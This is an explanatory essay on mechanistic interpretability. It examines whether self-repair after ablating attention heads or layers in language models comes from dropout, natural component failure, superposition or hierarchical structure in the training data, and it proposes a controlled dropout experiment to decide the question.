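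When Gong and colleagues repeated the name experiment, GPT-2 small kept about 89% of its logit difference without the name-movers. That is a share of the whole model's score, whereas the 70% for the Chinchilla model is the share of a drop that later layers made up for, so the higher figure is not evidence that dropout strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small.

The difference in which part was removed matters least, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads from Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text. Pythia was trained without dropout. The evidence that Llama was too is slightly weaker, since Liu and colleagues say only that its developers do not report using dropout. Self-repair without dropout is therefore not limited to factual prompts, the removal of whole layers or one company's model.

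Dropout may still strengthen self-repair, even though GPT-2's dropout removed individual numbers rather than whole heads. Comparing the model families that Rushing and Nanda tested can't show whether it does, because the families also differ in data, size and architecture.

### Could parts fail on their own during training?

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so it seems to have had no missing parts to adapt to. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, since the model apparently uses parameters to compensate for a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, causing "natural dropout". Tolerating a broken layer would then lower the training loss, so the robustness would be an adaptation.

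Wright's objection to Fisher applies here too, since a backup for a part that rarely fails is worth very little. Suppose a layer fails during 100 of 100,000 training steps and a backup reduces the damage by 0.5 each time. The backup is worth 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If dropout removed the layer 10% of the time, the same backup would be worth about 100 times as much. McGrath and colleagues did not measure how often layers fail in training, and the true rate could be far below one step in a thousand.

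One version of the idea needs fewer failures, perhaps only a single long one. While a layer is broken, gradient descent trains other layers to do its job. If the broken layer later recovers, the network has two parts that can do the job, and it may be a long time before anything removes the extra one, just as a redundant gene can take a very long time to decay.

If either version is right, saved copies of a model from different stages of training should show a component's contribution collapsing before its backup appears. Training runs with more of these collapses should also end with more self-repair.

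### A switch or a constant response?

The word "backup" suggests a part that is idle until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether this is accurate by weakening a component gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models from different families whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

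They set these core neurons to values between the one they take on the true statement and the one they take on the false statement. Call the setting λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about the verdict, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. If a later part switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. What they observed was close to a straight line,

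contribution = *a* + γλ,

where *a* and γ are constants for that part.

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = −0.8, the part contributes −0.3 in the intact model, slightly opposing the verdict, and +0.5 in the ablated model (λ = 0). The part responds to the core neuron in the same way in both cases, but a researcher who compared only these two models would see an unhelpful part become helpful and might call it a backup.

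Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ and so compensated for a weakened core. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at settings left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers chose units connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion that compensates may differ among other units. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven had a negative γ.

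This is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism, and it makes an intrinsic origin more plausible, because a part that always responds can be useful even when the network is intact. It doesn't rule out a role for dropout, which could have made γ more negative in GPT-2 without changing the straight-line form.

The experiment also reduces, but doesn't remove, Rushing and Nanda's worry that some self-repair merely results from pushing a model into states that never occur naturally. The response already appeared while the core neuron stayed within its natural range, but the combination of that neuron's value with the rest of the network's activity can still be unnatural.

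Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda estimated around 30%, but as a share of a head's direct effect on a single logit. The true-or-false verdict is a difference between logits, so much of the rescaling cancels out. When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Normalization therefore adds to self-repair in some measurements but does not create the backups.

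### Superposition

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another suggested cause. A network that tolerates interference between features might also tolerate losing part of a signal, and its robustness would then have a congruent origin. Tolerating a weaker signal, however, differs from restoring it. If later layers ignored small errors, their contributions would stay the same after an ablation, but in the Chinchilla model one attention layer's contribution rose sharply.

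Superposition could still be involved if some neurons correct interference and happen to correct the effects of ablation too. Rushing and Nanda removed one late head from Llama-7B and measured how much each of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated. In more than 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In a small Pythia model, different neurons compensated on different prompts, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens studied. That looks more like many specialized suppressors than a general correction for noise. Nobody has tested whether models with more superposition show more self-repair.

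### Does the structure of language produce backups?

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) varied the training data and followed the hydra effect through training. They started from the idea that a text contains several separate clues to the same hidden fact, such as its topic. Different parts of a network can each learn to use a different clue.

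Suppose there are two possible topics and each of three paragraphs favors the right one by 4 to 1. Together, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Without the evidence from one paragraph, the odds are 16 to 1, so the network still gives the right topic a probability of 94.1%. This is robustness but not self-repair, because on the logarithmic scale of logits the score drops by the missing paragraph's full share, from 4.16 to 2.77. Rohweder and colleagues therefore also assume that the correct token's score levels off as evidence accumulates, much as the output of an enzyme chain does.

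They trained pairs of small transformers on artificial sequences. In one version of the data, a hidden topic influenced every segment of a sequence. In the other, the segments had similar surface statistics but no common topic. When they removed single attention heads, later layers compensated in the networks trained with topics but barely did so in the others. This difference was large and held across random initializations. When they removed whole layers, the difference was too weak to be statistically significant after correction.

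A larger experiment gave a similar result. A model trained on an artificial grammar with nested structure developed the hydra effect, and an identical model trained on sequences with only short-range patterns did not. The model trained on nested structure compensated more strongly than OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text. In both, compensation appeared very early in training in the deeper layers and later settled in the middle ones.

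Since the networks in each comparison differed only in their data, dropout can't account for the difference. This supports an intrinsic origin that depends on the task. However, the score was the raw increase in later layers' support for the correct token, not a share of what the removed part had contributed. A head trained on data without topics may have contributed less, leaving less for later layers to restore.

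Their mathematical argument also implies more repair than experiments have found. Under its assumptions, removing one of the redundant parts does not lower the correct token's score on average, but both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found that repair is usually incomplete.

### The experiment that would decide it

The direct test is to train copies of one language model that differ only in dropout rate, for example 0%, 10% and 30%, using the same text in the same order and several random starts at each rate. Researchers would save each model at many points in training, remove heads and layers from every saved copy, and measure the direct and total effects.

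Dropout slows learning, so researchers should compare models trained with and without it once they predict text equally well, not after the same number of steps. The percentage repaired becomes extreme when a head's direct effect is near zero, so the slope across prompts that McGrath and colleagues used is a safer measure than an average percentage. Researchers would also need separate totals for attention layers that add more, layers that subtract less, and normalization, because if dropout increased only the first, a combined total might hide it.

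Suppose self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect without dropout and 80% with it. Dropout would then explain the extra 20 points and something else the first 60. The possible causes make different predictions:

| Main cause | If the dropout rate rises | When self-repair should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | It increases | Mostly after the model has learned the task |
| Natural dropout | It changes little, unless dropout also makes parts fail more often | After a part has failed |
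| Iterative inference or suppression | It stays about the same | While the model is learning the task |

Training another set of models with whole heads dropped would show whether the kind of loss matters. If dropping single numbers doesn't change how much models compensate for a lost head, but dropping whole heads increases it, then GPT-2's dropout probably didn't produce its backups.

No one appears to have published this experiment by December 2026, though a few studies come close. *RED* (2021) retrained an image network with different dropout rates in its last layer, ten times at each rate. Dropout considerably increased the number of parameters its method could remove by merging redundant neurons, but the results varied a lot between runs. The study measured duplication, not self-repair, so it shows only that dropout can affect redundancy when little else changes.

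*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked self-repair as a model was trained further on the name task. The repair of one name-mover head grew steadily and then shifted abruptly. The researchers suspected that dropout and a general strengthening of the heads involved had increased the number of backups. They did not test this by repeating the training with dropout switched off, which would have taken a small fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

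Liu and colleagues released Pythia models pretrained with and without dropout, and these would be enough for a first version of the full test. Finding out when the repair appears would also require copies saved during training.
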